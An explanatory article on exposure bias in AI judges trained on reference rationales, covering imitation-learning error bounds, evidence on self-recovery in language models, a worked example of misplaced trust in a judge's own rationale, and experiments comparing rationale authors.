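# Exposure bias in AI judges trained on reference rationales

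## How judges learn from written rationales, and what changes in use

An AI judge is a language model trained to evaluate the responses of other language models. Developers use judges to compare systems and to provide the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. Many judges write out their reasoning, called a rationale, before giving a verdict. They are often taught to do this by imitation, training on rationales that a stronger model or a person wrote for a large set of examples. In use, nobody supplies these rationales, so the judge must base its score on one it wrote itself. Exposure bias is the harm this change can cause.

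A judge receives a task and one or two responses to it, often with a scoring rubric. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward models, distinguishes pointwise scoring, which rates each response on its own, from pairwise scoring, which picks the better of two. It also separates scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative reward models, which write a critique. "Generative reward model" is thus another name for a judge that writes rationales.

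*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives a short example. A user asks how to improve reward models, and the response recommends better preference data and a better preference model. The judge writes in its rationale that both suggestions are correct, but that the response leaves out the idea of generating critiques out loud. It then gives a score of 0.379. Other judges write the score as ordinary text, usually a whole number from 1 to 5. In the format used in *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025), each rationale ends with the fixed phrase "So the overall score is", which marks where the reasoning stops and the score begins.

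Writing a rationale takes a lot of computation, and the gain in accuracy can be modest. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared their best scalar reward models with their best generative ones. The generative models scored 84.2% against the scalar models' 82.4% on the RM-Bench benchmark, and 75.1% against 73.7% on JudgeBench, but used more than a hundred times as much computation per evaluation. The two kinds of model started from different base models, so the rationales may not account for the whole gain.

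### The judge as two factors

Write $x$ for the input, $r$ for the rationale and $y$ for the score. A judge assigns a probability to every combination of rationale and score, and the chain rule of probability splits it in two:

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

The factor $p(r \mid x)$ describes how the judge writes rationales. The factor $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the scorer, which turns the input and a rationale into a score. In most judges, the scorer is the language model predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) after the rationale. Ankner and colleagues instead add a small output layer to the same network, which outputs a number once the critique is complete.

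Standard fine-tuning starts from triples $(x, r^*, y^*)$, where $r^*$ is a reference rationale and $y^*$ is the gold score, the score that the training data treats as correct. It adjusts the judge to minimise

$$L = -\log p(r^* \mid x) \;-\; \log p(y^* \mid x, r^*)$$

The term $-\log p(r^* \mid x)$ is small when the judge gives the reference rationale a high probability, so minimizing it trains the judge to write like the teacher. The term $-\log p(y^* \mid x, r^*)$ trains the scorer to predict the gold score from $x$ and the *reference* rationale.

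In use, the judge has no reference rationale $r^*$, so it samples its own, $\hat r \sim p(r \mid x)$, and the scorer uses $p(y \mid x, \hat r)$. The training loss has no term that measures how well the scorer does on $\hat r$.

This would not matter if the judge imitated its teacher perfectly, because its rationales would then follow the same distribution as the reference ones. But a judge is typically much smaller than its teacher and sees a limited number of examples, so some difference remains. The harm depends on how far the judge's rationales are from the teacher's and how strongly that distance affects the scorer. Chiang and colleagues and Ankner and colleagues both thought the gap serious enough to retrain their judges on rationales the judges had written themselves.

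Some developers sample several rationales for the same input and average the scores; Wang and colleagues average 32. Averaging makes the score depend less on any one sampled rationale, but it doesn't remove the mismatch, because the judge still writes all the rationales itself.

### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

The same switch takes place on a smaller scale within the rationale itself. A language model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it:

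$$p(r \mid x) = \prod_t p(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})$$

During training, the tokens $r_{<t}$ come from the reference text, regardless of what the model would have written. This is called teacher forcing, which *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes as taking the ground truth as input at each time step. Suppose a reference rationale reads "The proof is correct until the last step". When the judge learns to predict "last", it is given the six reference words before it. In use, the judge has no reference text and must continue from its own words, which might be "The proof is correct and" instead.

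The idea comes from work on recurrent neural networks, an earlier kind of sequence model. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues pointed out that an early mistake goes back into the model as input and can lead it into states it never encountered in training. Later that year, in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named the problem exposure bias, because the model is exposed only to the training data and never to its own predictions.

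Those early systems wrote image captions and translations, where the text was the final output. A judge usually writes a rationale to help it reach a verdict. A clumsy or unusual rationale is harmless if the scorer still gives the right score, but the scorer can also misinterpret a fluent rationale and give the wrong one. Exposure bias in a judge therefore covers both the next token, which depends on the rationale so far, and the score, which depends on the whole rationale.

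In reinforcement learning terms, training is off-policy when the text comes from another model or a person, and on-policy when it comes from the model being trained or a recent copy of it. Standard fine-tuning on reference rationales is off-policy.

### Where reference rationales come from

The best-known collection is the Feedback Collection, which Kim, Shin and colleagues built with GPT-4 in *Prometheus* (2023). They wrote 50 scoring rubrics by hand and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20,000 instructions to suit the rubrics and five responses to each instruction, one for every score from 1 to 5, with feedback justifying the score, for a total of 100,000 responses. The judge receives the instruction, the response, the rubric and a reference answer that would earn a 5, and it learns to produce the feedback and then the score. GPT-4 wrote each response and its feedback to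 fit a gold score chosen beforehand, so the feedback consists of hindsight rationales.

Ankner and colleagues would have preferred critiques written by people, but used Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct instead. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two responses to each prompt. The 405B model picked the better response and wrote step-by-step feedback on what was right and wrong in each. The judges trained on this feedback had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so the 405B model was about 50 times the size of one judge and about 6 times the size of the other.

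Human rationales exist too, though they are shorter and scarcer. HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from Wang and colleagues at the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains 40,476 samples. Three to five annotators compared the two responses in each sample and justified their choice in 10 to 50 English words. They could search the internet but not use language models. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their own generative reward models, rather than training them to imitate these justifications. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a judge on human critiques from HelpSteer3 as one of its baselines. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 examples in its training mixture had a human critique, and the rest had just a preference label.

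According to Chiang and colleagues (2025), most earlier work on judges trained them by default on a teacher's rationale followed by the gold score. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, still treat teacher-written explanations as the common convention for two families of methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes complete judgements, and the judge learns to imitate those whose verdict matches the gold label. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the judge trains on pairs of teacher judgements, one with the correct verdict and one with the wrong one, and learns to favour the correct one. Both judgements in a pair come from the teacher, so this training is off-policy too.

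Reinforcement learning, which needs only the input and the gold label, has become more common. In October 2026, Li and colleagues called rewarding the final verdict a common approach to training generative reward models. None of these papers counts how many judges are trained each way, but their descriptions suggest that imitation has gone from the default to one of several standard methods. Newer systems also still use it as a first stage. Li and colleagues pair their judge with an auxiliary critic, which they first fine-tune on targets that a larger model derived from human critiques. Part of that critic checks the judge's work, and its training inputs include critiques sampled from the judge itself so that they match what it will receive later, a precaution that standard fine-tuning of a judge omits.

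### Newer responses are a separate mismatch

The responses under evaluation can also change between training and use, because developers keep releasing new models. This is a change in $x$, whereas exposure bias concerns $r$. Exposure bias can arise even when $x$ comes from the training set, and Chiang and colleagues measured it on such inputs.

Singh and colleagues trained judges on responses from older, weaker models. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, every judge was less accurate on responses from newer, stronger models, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining on the stronger models' responses raised accuracy on those responses in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

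A judge that has fallen behind the models it evaluates needs training on new inputs, while a judge with exposure bias needs training on its own rationales, possibly for the inputs it already has. The two problems may overlap. All the judges in this experiment learned from teacher-written explanations, and a judge given an unfamiliar response might well write a rationale less like anything its teacher wrote. Exposure bias could therefore account for some of the measured loss, but the experiment's design does not separate the two problems.

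### How researchers measure a judge

For a judge that gives numerical scores, there are two usual measures of agreement with the gold scores. Pearson correlation captures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together on a straight line:

$$\mathrm{corr}(\hat y, y^*) = \frac{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})(y^*_i - \bar{y^*})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat y_i - \bar{\hat y})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (y^*_i - \bar{y^*})^2}}$$

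Here $\hat y_i$ is the judge's score for response $i$, and the bars denote averages. The value runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a miss, in points on the scoring scale, with large misses weighing more heavily:

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat y_i - y^*_i)^2}$$

Correlation and RMSE can disagree. If the gold scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 even though the RMSE is one point. Correlation is enough for ranking responses, but a developer who wants to discard every response scored below 3 needs the RMSE.

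Kim and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter judge reached a correlation of 0.897 with human scores across 45 rubrics, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. However, the Feedback Bench, a common test set for such judges, comes from the same GPT-4 procedure as the Feedback Collection, so a high correlation there means agreement with GPT-4, rather than with human scorers, on familiar kinds of material.

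When the gold label is a preference, pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the preferred response or scores it higher. Guessing yields 50%. Judges that see both responses at once sometimes favour whichever comes first. Consistent accuracy, the measure in the shelf-life experiments, guards against this. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as correct only if the judge is right both times.

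Ankner and colleagues measured pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs. Wang and colleagues argued in 2025 that this benchmark was outdated because the best models exceeded 95% and formatting revealed the correct answer in some pairs. Its results are still useful for comparing two versions of the same judge, which is the comparison that matters for exposure bias.

Best-of-N win rate measures how well a judge selects responses for downstream use. A model writes N responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the top-scoring response is compared with one from a fixed opponent. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the selected response wins. Ankner and colleagues used 500 prompts and values of N from 2 to 16, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct writing the responses and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the opponent. They averaged over four sets of responses because the win rate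 varied widely with the responses sampled. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct decided the winners, and it had also chosen the preferred responses in the training data and written the reference critiques. A higher win rate therefore shows closer agreement with this teacher model, and human readers might have chosen differently.

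## Two ways the mismatch does harm: drifting text and misplaced trust

A judge trained on reference rationales can go wrong in two ways when it has to write its own. Its text can drift as later words build on an early mistake. When it scores, it may also rely on its own rationale as heavily as it learned to rely on the teacher's, even though its own is less accurate. Researchers studied drift in robots and self-driving cars long before AI judges existed, and they disagree about how much it affects language models. Misplaced trust has received less attention, but a short calculation shows that it can make a judge worse than one that writes no rationale.

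### How one slip leads to more

If a judge marking a correct proof wrongly writes early on that the third line divides by zero, it has to continue from a sentence that good reference rationales for correct proofs don't contain. It was never trained on what to write next. It would naturally go on to say that the later lines depend on the third and are therefore wrong too. Each statement follows sensibly from the one before, but the rationale ends up unlike anything the teacher would have written.

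The theory of such drift comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions from recorded demonstrations. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees mostly the middle of the road. If it drifts towards the edge, it steers worse because the recordings contain few examples from there. For a judge, the text so far corresponds to the car's position, the next token to the steering decision, and the teacher to the driver.

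Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a limit on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's expected total cost and $J(\hat\pi)$ is the learner's. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner's decision differs from the expert's, averaged over the situations that the *expert* encounters. One factor of $T$ arises because the learner has $T$ chances to leave the expert's path, so it leaves with probability at most $T\varepsilon$. The other arises because, in the worst case, the learner then incurs a cost of 1 at every remaining step.

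Take a rationale of 200 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand. If someone corrected the text after every token, as teacher forcing does, the judge would make 0.2 mistakes on average. The bound allows 40. Some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen gave in 2006, in which the expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

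With the same figures, this comes to about 18. The formula applies to a string of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule derives each digit from the one before. A mistake makes every later digit wrong until another mistake undoes it.

Some mistakes have shorter-lived effects. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong decision can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ now measures the error rate in the situations the *learner* meets. When the expert could recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to length. Their algorithm, DAgger, trains the learner to keep its error rate low in the situations it meets, and is a precursor of the methods that mix reference text with the model's own.

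The quadratic bound fits a judge poorly for two reasons. First, it counts every departure from the expert as an error, but two good critics rarely choose the same words. Counted that way, $\varepsilon$ would be far above one in a thousand, and once it passes $1/T$ the bound exceeds the worst possible loss and rules nothing out. Second, the bound adds up mistakes from every step, but a judge's user cares mainly about the verdict. A slip can spoil only one verdict, however long the rationale, so the same argument limits the loss to $T\varepsilon$, which in the example is a 20-point rise in the chance of a wrong verdict. Longer rationales are still more exposed than short ones, but the bound grows linearly with length rather than quadratically.

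### Bounds that do not grow with length

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that even linear growth is avoidable under some conditions. In imitation learning, behaviour cloning means training on an expert's recorded decisions, and standard fine-tuning on reference rationales is a case of it. The argument depends on the loss that fine-tuning minimises, $-\log p(r^* \mid x)$, which is a sum over tokens and also the negative log-probability of the whole rationale. Training therefore fits the distribution of whole rationales as well as each next token.

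Suppose that the student is one of a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate models, that one of the candidates equals the teacher, and that the training data contains $n$ rationales. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained student satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance between the student's and the teacher's distributions over whole texts, a measure that is zero when the two coincide. The length $T$ does not appear. The distance also limits the loss in quality. For any measure of a complete text that runs from 0 to 1, such as the chance that its final verdict is correct, the student's average falls short of the teacher's by at most $D_H$.

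The result holds only if the student can represent the teacher exactly and the total reward at stake does not grow with length. The number of candidate models must also not grow too much as the text gets longer, which is easier to ensure when the student uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Quadratic growth can return when every step earns a reward and the teacher chooses at random, as a language model does when it samples. Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that imitation got no worse as the tasks grew longer. Small experiments with language models gave broadly similar results, though the paper describes them as "more nuanced".

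A judge meets the condition about reward, since it has one verdict to get right. The condition about representing the teacher is harder to meet. Ankner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on critiques from a model about 50 times its size, and the small model is unlikely to reproduce the large one exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, and they give distilling a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. Suppose the best student that the architecture allows lies within a squared distance $\eta^2$ of the teacher. Even with unlimited data, next-token training can settle on a student whose squared distance is of the order of $\eta^2 T$, so the error can again grow with the length $T$ of the text.

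Changing the loss helps only to a limited extent. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up losses token by token has cases in which the gap grows at least in proportion to length, even when the expert corrects the learner's own attempts. A different statistical method avoids this growth in principle but is impractical to compute. But these are worst cases. Ordinary next-token training does not amplify the error when the teacher is close to some possible student by a stricter measure than Hellinger distance. How close real judges are to their teachers by that measure is an empirical question.

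### Evidence that language models recover

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports an attempt to measure the drift directly. The experiment used a 16-layer transformer trained on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. The model received the first 20 words of an article, followed by a passage of 20 to 60 words from either the real article or its own output, and then wrote the next 20 words. If drift were serious, the model should write better after real text than after its own, and the gap should widen as the passage gets longer.

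The advantage was tiny and did not widen. On standard automatic measures of quality and diversity, scores after real text were at most about 1% higher than after the model's own text. In a later version of the paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, the ratio of the two scores was between 0.998 and 1.010 for 100-word passages. Shuffling the words of the real passage produced a 6% gap at 20 words and a 10% gap at 60, which shows that the measure could detect damage. Human raters also found little difference after 60-word passages, rating the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 when the passage was real and 3.59 when the model had written it. Their ratings for consistency with the preceding text were 3.93 and 3.80.

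Another of their tests is closer to how a judge is trained. A 4-layer student trained on text sampled from a 16-layer teacher remained much weaker, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real text) of 84 against the teacher's 24. Yet the student's next-word predictions were at most about 3% further from the teacher's when the preceding text was the student's own rather than the teacher's. Again the gap did not grow as the text got longer, so the worst cases in the theory may be uncommon in ordinary text.

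He et al. suggest that language models can recover from their own errors. When they shuffled a passage and had a model continue it, the effect of the shuffling faded as the model wrote more. A model that starts a sentence awkwardly can still finish it well or write a better one next.

A judge's prose can recover while its facts stay wrong. One sample in the paper by He et al. concerns Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer. Continuing from its own text, the model wrote that he flew Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. The sample reads well enough as imitation Wikipedia, and He et al. saw no noticeable difference in quality between it and the one that followed real text. A similar invention in a judge's rationale, such as a division by zero that never happened, could change the verdict. He et al. also concede that passing their tests does not show that a model is good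 in general, because a model that ignored all earlier words would pass easily.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) came to the opposite conclusion. It analyses text generation as imitation learning and reports that errors accumulate and make the text worse. It also explains why perplexity misses this. Researchers compute perplexity on reference text, where the preceding words are always correct, so a model's score is weak evidence of what happens after its own mistakes.

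In the position paper *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) treat it as settled that small errors accumulate with length until the model's reasoning collapses. They argue for this but don't measure it, and the existing measurements are mixed. As part of their argument, they point out that an expert wrote everything before the current token in the training data, so the model learns to continue as if every earlier step were correct. It gets no practice at noticing a mistake and going back to fix it. This is a problem of trust as much as of drift, and it is most acute where the rationale ends and the score begins.

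### Trust learned from better rationales

The scorer can misuse a rationale even when the text has not drifted. If a reference rationale contains the claim that a program handles empty lists correctly, the program almost always does, so checking the code would do little to improve the scorer's accuracy in training. In use, the judge may write the same sentence just as confidently but be wrong much more often, and the scorer still gives it as much weight as it learned to give the teacher's.

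Fluent writing does not prevent this problem. The scorer needs an estimate of how often such statements are true, which depends on who wrote them. A student that copies its teacher's style well may even make the problem worse, because its text gives fewer clues that a weaker model wrote it.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed an extreme version of this error in *Shaking the foundations*. In their example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert, without seeing what the expert knew, correctly learns that in the recordings each box is opened half the time and the opened box always contains the prize.

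Now the model has to choose a box itself. It picks one at random, based on the recordings, and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location had determined it. The model draws the same inference from its own choice, which the prize's location did not determine. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In their notation, the model computes $P(\text{prize} \mid a) = 1$, where $a$ is the opened box, when it should compute $P(\text{prize} \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. The operator $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks the choice as the model's own intervention, which can affect what follows but is not evidence about what came before.

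Hindsight rationales put a judge in almost the same position. Whoever writes one has access to the gold score, as GPT-4 did when it wrote the Feedback Collection, so the rationale can reveal information about the score that the input does not. But the judge samples its own rationale $\hat r$ from $x$ alone. Given $x$, that rationale contains no further information about the gold score, so a scorer that treats it like a reference rationale makes the same mistake as the model with the boxes.

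Strictly, the argument requires the expert to have seen something hidden from the model. Ortega and colleagues note that the delusion does less harm when the observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. A teacher that wrote its rationale from the same input as the judge, without the gold score, had no such hidden information. But a stronger teacher can infer more from an input than a weaker judge can, so its rationale may affect the judge much as hidden information would. Ortega and colleagues do not prove this extension.

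A judge's own rationale is also more useful than a random choice of box, because working through a proof line by line can expose an error that a single reading would miss. A scorer with unlimited ability could get everything it needed from $x$ and would gain nothing from $\hat r$, but real scorers are limited. A judge should therefore give its own rationale some weight, but usually less than it should give a better author's rationale.

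### A worked example

We can quantify this with a simple model. Let $q$ be the true quality of a response, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer has two noisy estimates of $q$. The first, $d = q + e_d$, comes from reading the response directly, and its error has variance 0.5. The second, $c = q + e_c$, comes from the rationale. The variance of $e_c$ is 0.1 for a reference rationale and 1 for the judge's own. All errors have mean 0 and are independent of one another and of $q$. The scorer outputs $w_c c + w_d d$, and training chooses the weights that minimize the mean squared error.

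The best weights are proportional to precision, which is one divided by the error variance. With reference rationales, the rationale has a precision of $1/0.1 = 10$ and the direct reading has a precision of $1/0.5 = 2$. The known spread of quality adds a precision of 1, which pulls every estimate towards the average. The total is 13, so the weights are 10/13 on the rationale and 2/13 on the direct reading. The mean squared error is $1/13$, or about 0.077.

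In use, the judge keeps these weights but has only its own rationale. The error is now

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{13}\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac{10}{13}\right)^2 \cdot 1 + \left(\tfrac{2}{13}\right)^2 \cdot 0.5 = \tfrac{103}{169} \approx 0.61$$

Nearly all of it comes from the middle term, which multiplies the rationale's own error by a weight suited to a far more accurate rationale. A judge that wrote no rationale would put a weight of 2/3 on its direct reading and have an error of 0.33. Refitting the weights on the judge's own rationales gives a weight of 1/4 to the rationale and 1/2 to the direct reading, with an error of 0.25.

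| Rationale and weights | Weight on rationale | Weight on direct reading | Mean squared error | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rationale, weights fitted to it | 10/13 | 2/13 | 0.077 | 0.96 |
| Own rationale, same weights | 10/13 | 2/13 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| No rationale | 0 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Own rationale, weights refitted | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.87 |

A judge trained on excellent reference rationales can do worse than one trained without rationales, even though the rationales it writes contain useful information. This is partly because the more accurate the reference rationales are, the less the scorer learns to use the response itself.

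The calculation also separates two sources of added error. Moving from reference rationales to the judge's own raises the error from 0.077 to 0.61. Even with the best possible weights, it would rise to 0.25, because the judge's rationales are less accurate. The rest of the increase, from 0.25 to 0.61, comes from misplaced trust, and training the scorer on the judge's own rationales removes only this part.

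Part of that extra error arises because the judge's scores are too spread out. Shrinking them all towards the average by the best constant factor would lower the error from 0.61 to 0.41. That is still worse than having no rationale, because the scorer would still give the rationale five times the weight of the direct reading, when it should give the direct reading twice the weight of the rationale. Adjusting the final scores therefore can't replace retraining.

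A judge that uses the weights it learned from reference rationales does worse than a judge without rationales once the error variance of its own rationales exceeds 0.53. Its rationales can be about five times as noisy as the teacher's and still help a little, although they would help more with refitted weights.

The model's most important omission is that a judge's errors are probably not independent. The same network reads the response and writes the rationale, so a misunderstanding is likely to affect both. Suppose the rationale repeats the error of the direct reading and adds further noise of variance 0.5. Its total error variance is still 1, but it adds no information to the direct reading. Refitting then gives the rationale no weight and an error of 0.33, the same as having no rationale, while the weights learned from reference rationales give an error of 0.73. Averaging several rationales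 does not remove a misunderstanding they share, so assuming independence also overstates the benefit of averaging. Under that assumption, the average of ten of the judge's own rationales would be as accurate as one reference rationale, and the mismatch would vanish.

The example also omits things that favour a real judge. A real judge's scorer is not a fixed weighted sum, and may give a rationale less weight if it hedges, contradicts itself or plainly misquotes the response. In most judges, the same network writes the rationale and produces the score, so learning to write good rationales may also improve its direct reading of the response. The example proves that misplaced trust can outweigh the benefit of a rationale, but its variances are invented. Only experiments on trained judges, such as those by Chiang and colleagues, can show how large the effect is.

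### Precedents in image recognition and question answering

Concept bottleneck models have the same two-part structure as a judge that writes rationales. They first predict human-defined concepts, then predict the final label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one model that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and another that identifies 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

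Developers can train the label predictor on the true concepts that people recorded, which corresponds to training a scorer on reference rationales, or on the concepts that the model predicts. In use, it receives predicted concepts either way. On the X-rays, training on true concepts gave an RMSE of 0.435 on a scale from 0 to 3, and training on predicted concepts gave 0.418. The difference is in the expected direction but small, and results for true concepts varied by ±0.024 between training runs. On the birds, the error rates were about the same, at 24.0% with true concepts and 24.3% with predicted ones. The bird model gets only about 3% of its concepts wrong, which may leave little room for a mismatch.

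Stronger evidence is that the ranking of the two predictors reversed when Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted X-ray concepts with the true ones at test time. Both improved, but the predictor trained on true concepts became the more accurate. Each predictor was therefore better than the other on the kind of input it had learned from, as a mismatch implies. If one were simply the better predictor, it would have been more accurate on both kinds. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) takes for granted that training on true concepts tends to perform worse because of this mismatch.

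However, the label predictor in these models never receives the image, so it cannot rely on the concepts at the expense of reading the image directly. That may be why the X-ray results do not show the worst outcome in the worked example. A standard network with no concepts had an RMSE of 0.441, slightly worse than either concept model. On the birds, the standard network did much better than the concept models, with an error rate of 17.5%, but training on predicted concepts did not narrow the gap, so the mismatch was not the cause.

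Written explanations are closer to rationales. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, collected human explanations for a multiple-choice test of common sense. People wrote them after seeing the correct answers, so these too were hindsight rationales. A classifier scored 63.8% without explanations, 89.8% with human explanations in both training and testing, and 72.6% with a language model's explanations in both. The 17-point drop from human to generated explanations corresponds to the move from 0.077 to 0.25 in the worked example, because the generated explanations were less informative but the classifier had been trained on the kind it would receive.

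The experiment did not test a classifier that trained on human explanations and then used generated ones. One classifier trained on human explanations but received none in testing, and it scored 65.5%. On a harder version of the test with five answer choices, it scored 58.2%, ahead of the classifier without explanations at 56.7%. The classifier that used generated explanations in both training and testing came last, with 55.7%. Many of its mistakes were on questions where the generated explanation contained the correct answer, so a classifier can rely too little on explanations even without a mismatch between training and testing.

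Explanations could also mislead. When Rajani and colleagues rewrote the explanations for 50 examples to point to a wrong answer, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%. A classifier without explanations scored 50%.

The missing combination appears in 2018 work by Camburu and colleagues, which Rajani and colleagues describe. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that read only human explanations, not the sentences, was 96.83% accurate. But a model that had to write an explanation and then answer from it alone was up to three percentage points less accurate than a model that simply answered. As with the judge in the worked example, explanations were an excellent guide in training but lowered accuracy in use. The comparison does not include a classifier retrained on generated explanations, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from misplaced trust and how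 much from poorer explanations.

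## How the mismatch changes a judge's mistakes

Chiang and colleagues tested how much a judge's accuracy depends on who wrote the rationale it scores from. They fine-tuned a judge on GPT-4's rationales from the Feedback Collection, then had it score the responses in that training set twice, first with GPT-4's rationales and then with rationales it wrote itself. With nothing else changed, the RMSE rose from 0.12 to 0.63 points on the five-point scale.

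They trained another judge from the original model, using the same gold scores but with rationales that the GPT-4-trained judge had written. Its RMSE was 0.45, both on the rationales it had trained on and on new ones it wrote itself.

| Judge giving the score | Author of the rationale | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on GPT-4's rationales | GPT-4 (training text) | 0.12 |
| Trained on GPT-4's rationales | The same judge | 0.63 |
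| Retrained | The GPT-4-trained judge (training text) | 0.45 |
| Retrained | The retrained judge | 0.45 |

If a judge's errors were all exactly one point, an RMSE of 0.12 would mean it scored one response in 70 wrong. An RMSE of 0.45 would mean one in five, and 0.63 would mean two in five.

The error of 0.12 makes the judge look more accurate than it is. GPT-4 knew the gold score when it wrote each rationale, so the text largely reveals the score. One sample rationale praises a response as practical, original and effective, and the score that follows is 5. The judge had also trained on these exact rationales. The error therefore shows how well the scorer reads GPT-4's text, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge evaluates a response. No amount of retraining would bring a judge's error down to 0.12 in use, because it would not have a rationale written by someone who knew the gold score.

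A fairer comparison is between the two judges' errors on their own rationales, 0.63 and 0.45. Retraining cuts the squared error by about half, from 0.40 to 0.20. If the worked example is a good guide, the half that retraining removes is roughly the part caused by misplaced trust.

This estimate compares rationales by two different judges, and the retrained judge might write better ones. The table includes a partial check, in which both judges scored the same rationales, written by the GPT-4-trained judge. The GPT-4-trained judge had an error of 0.63 and the retrained judge 0.45, and better writing cannot explain that difference. The retrained judge had trained on those rationales, which might have helped it, but it did just as well on new rationales it wrote itself.

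Chiang and colleagues raise a rival explanation, that the GPT-4-trained judge may have memorised its training rationales and their scores and failed to generalise. It would then also do badly on fresh GPT-4 rationales, whereas a judge with misplaced trust would do well on them. The experiment did not include fresh GPT-4 rationales, so it cannot show which explanation is right. However, the retrained judge had the same opportunity to memorise its training rationales and was no more accurate on them than on new ones, which is some evidence that memorisation is not the full explanation.

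All four figures also come from responses in the training set. Errors on new responses are probably larger, and the share that retraining removes could differ.

### Good rationales, bad scores

The judge's own rationales looked nearly as good as GPT-4's. Chiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade both rationales for each of 200 training-set responses on whether they followed the rubric and were based on the response's content. GPT-4's rationales averaged 4.78 out of 5 and the judge's averaged 4.50, a small drop compared with the fivefold rise in scoring error.

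A scorer that relies too heavily on the rationale would produce this pattern. A rationale can be well organised, faithful to the rubric and slightly too generous. Someone grading the rationale would barely mark it down, but a scorer that learned from GPT-4's precise wording may raise the score by a whole point in response.

A minority of seriously mistaken rationales could also account for both the drop in the average grade and the RMSE. If one rationale in seven lost two marks and the rest matched GPT-4's, the average grade would fall by about 0.28, as it did. If one score in ten were wrong by two points and the rest were exact, the RMSE would be 0.63.

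The grading also has weaknesses, because GPT-4 was grading its own rationales against the judge's and saw the gold score next to each one, even when the judge had argued for a different score. This probably lowered the judge's grades, so its prose may be even closer to GPT-4's than the grades indicate.

The judges' rationales differ measurably from GPT-4's. Mistral-7B, the model both judges started from, had a perplexity of 7.78 on GPT-4's rationales, 6.67 on those of the GPT-4-trained judge and 6.34 on those of the retrained judge. The judges' wording is more predictable to Mistral-7B, but this has no direct bearing on whether the rationales are accurate. Finding a sample of rationales sensible doesn't rule out exposure bias, so developers need to check the scores as well.

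### Variance between runs

The swap test measures the size of the error but not its form. Drift and misplaced trust should cause several kinds of mistake, and researchers have observed all of them in AI judges. However, most of those judges were general-purpose models that had been prompted, not trained on reference rationales, so their mistakes must have another cause. The most direct evidence that the mismatch itself matters comes from variance between runs.

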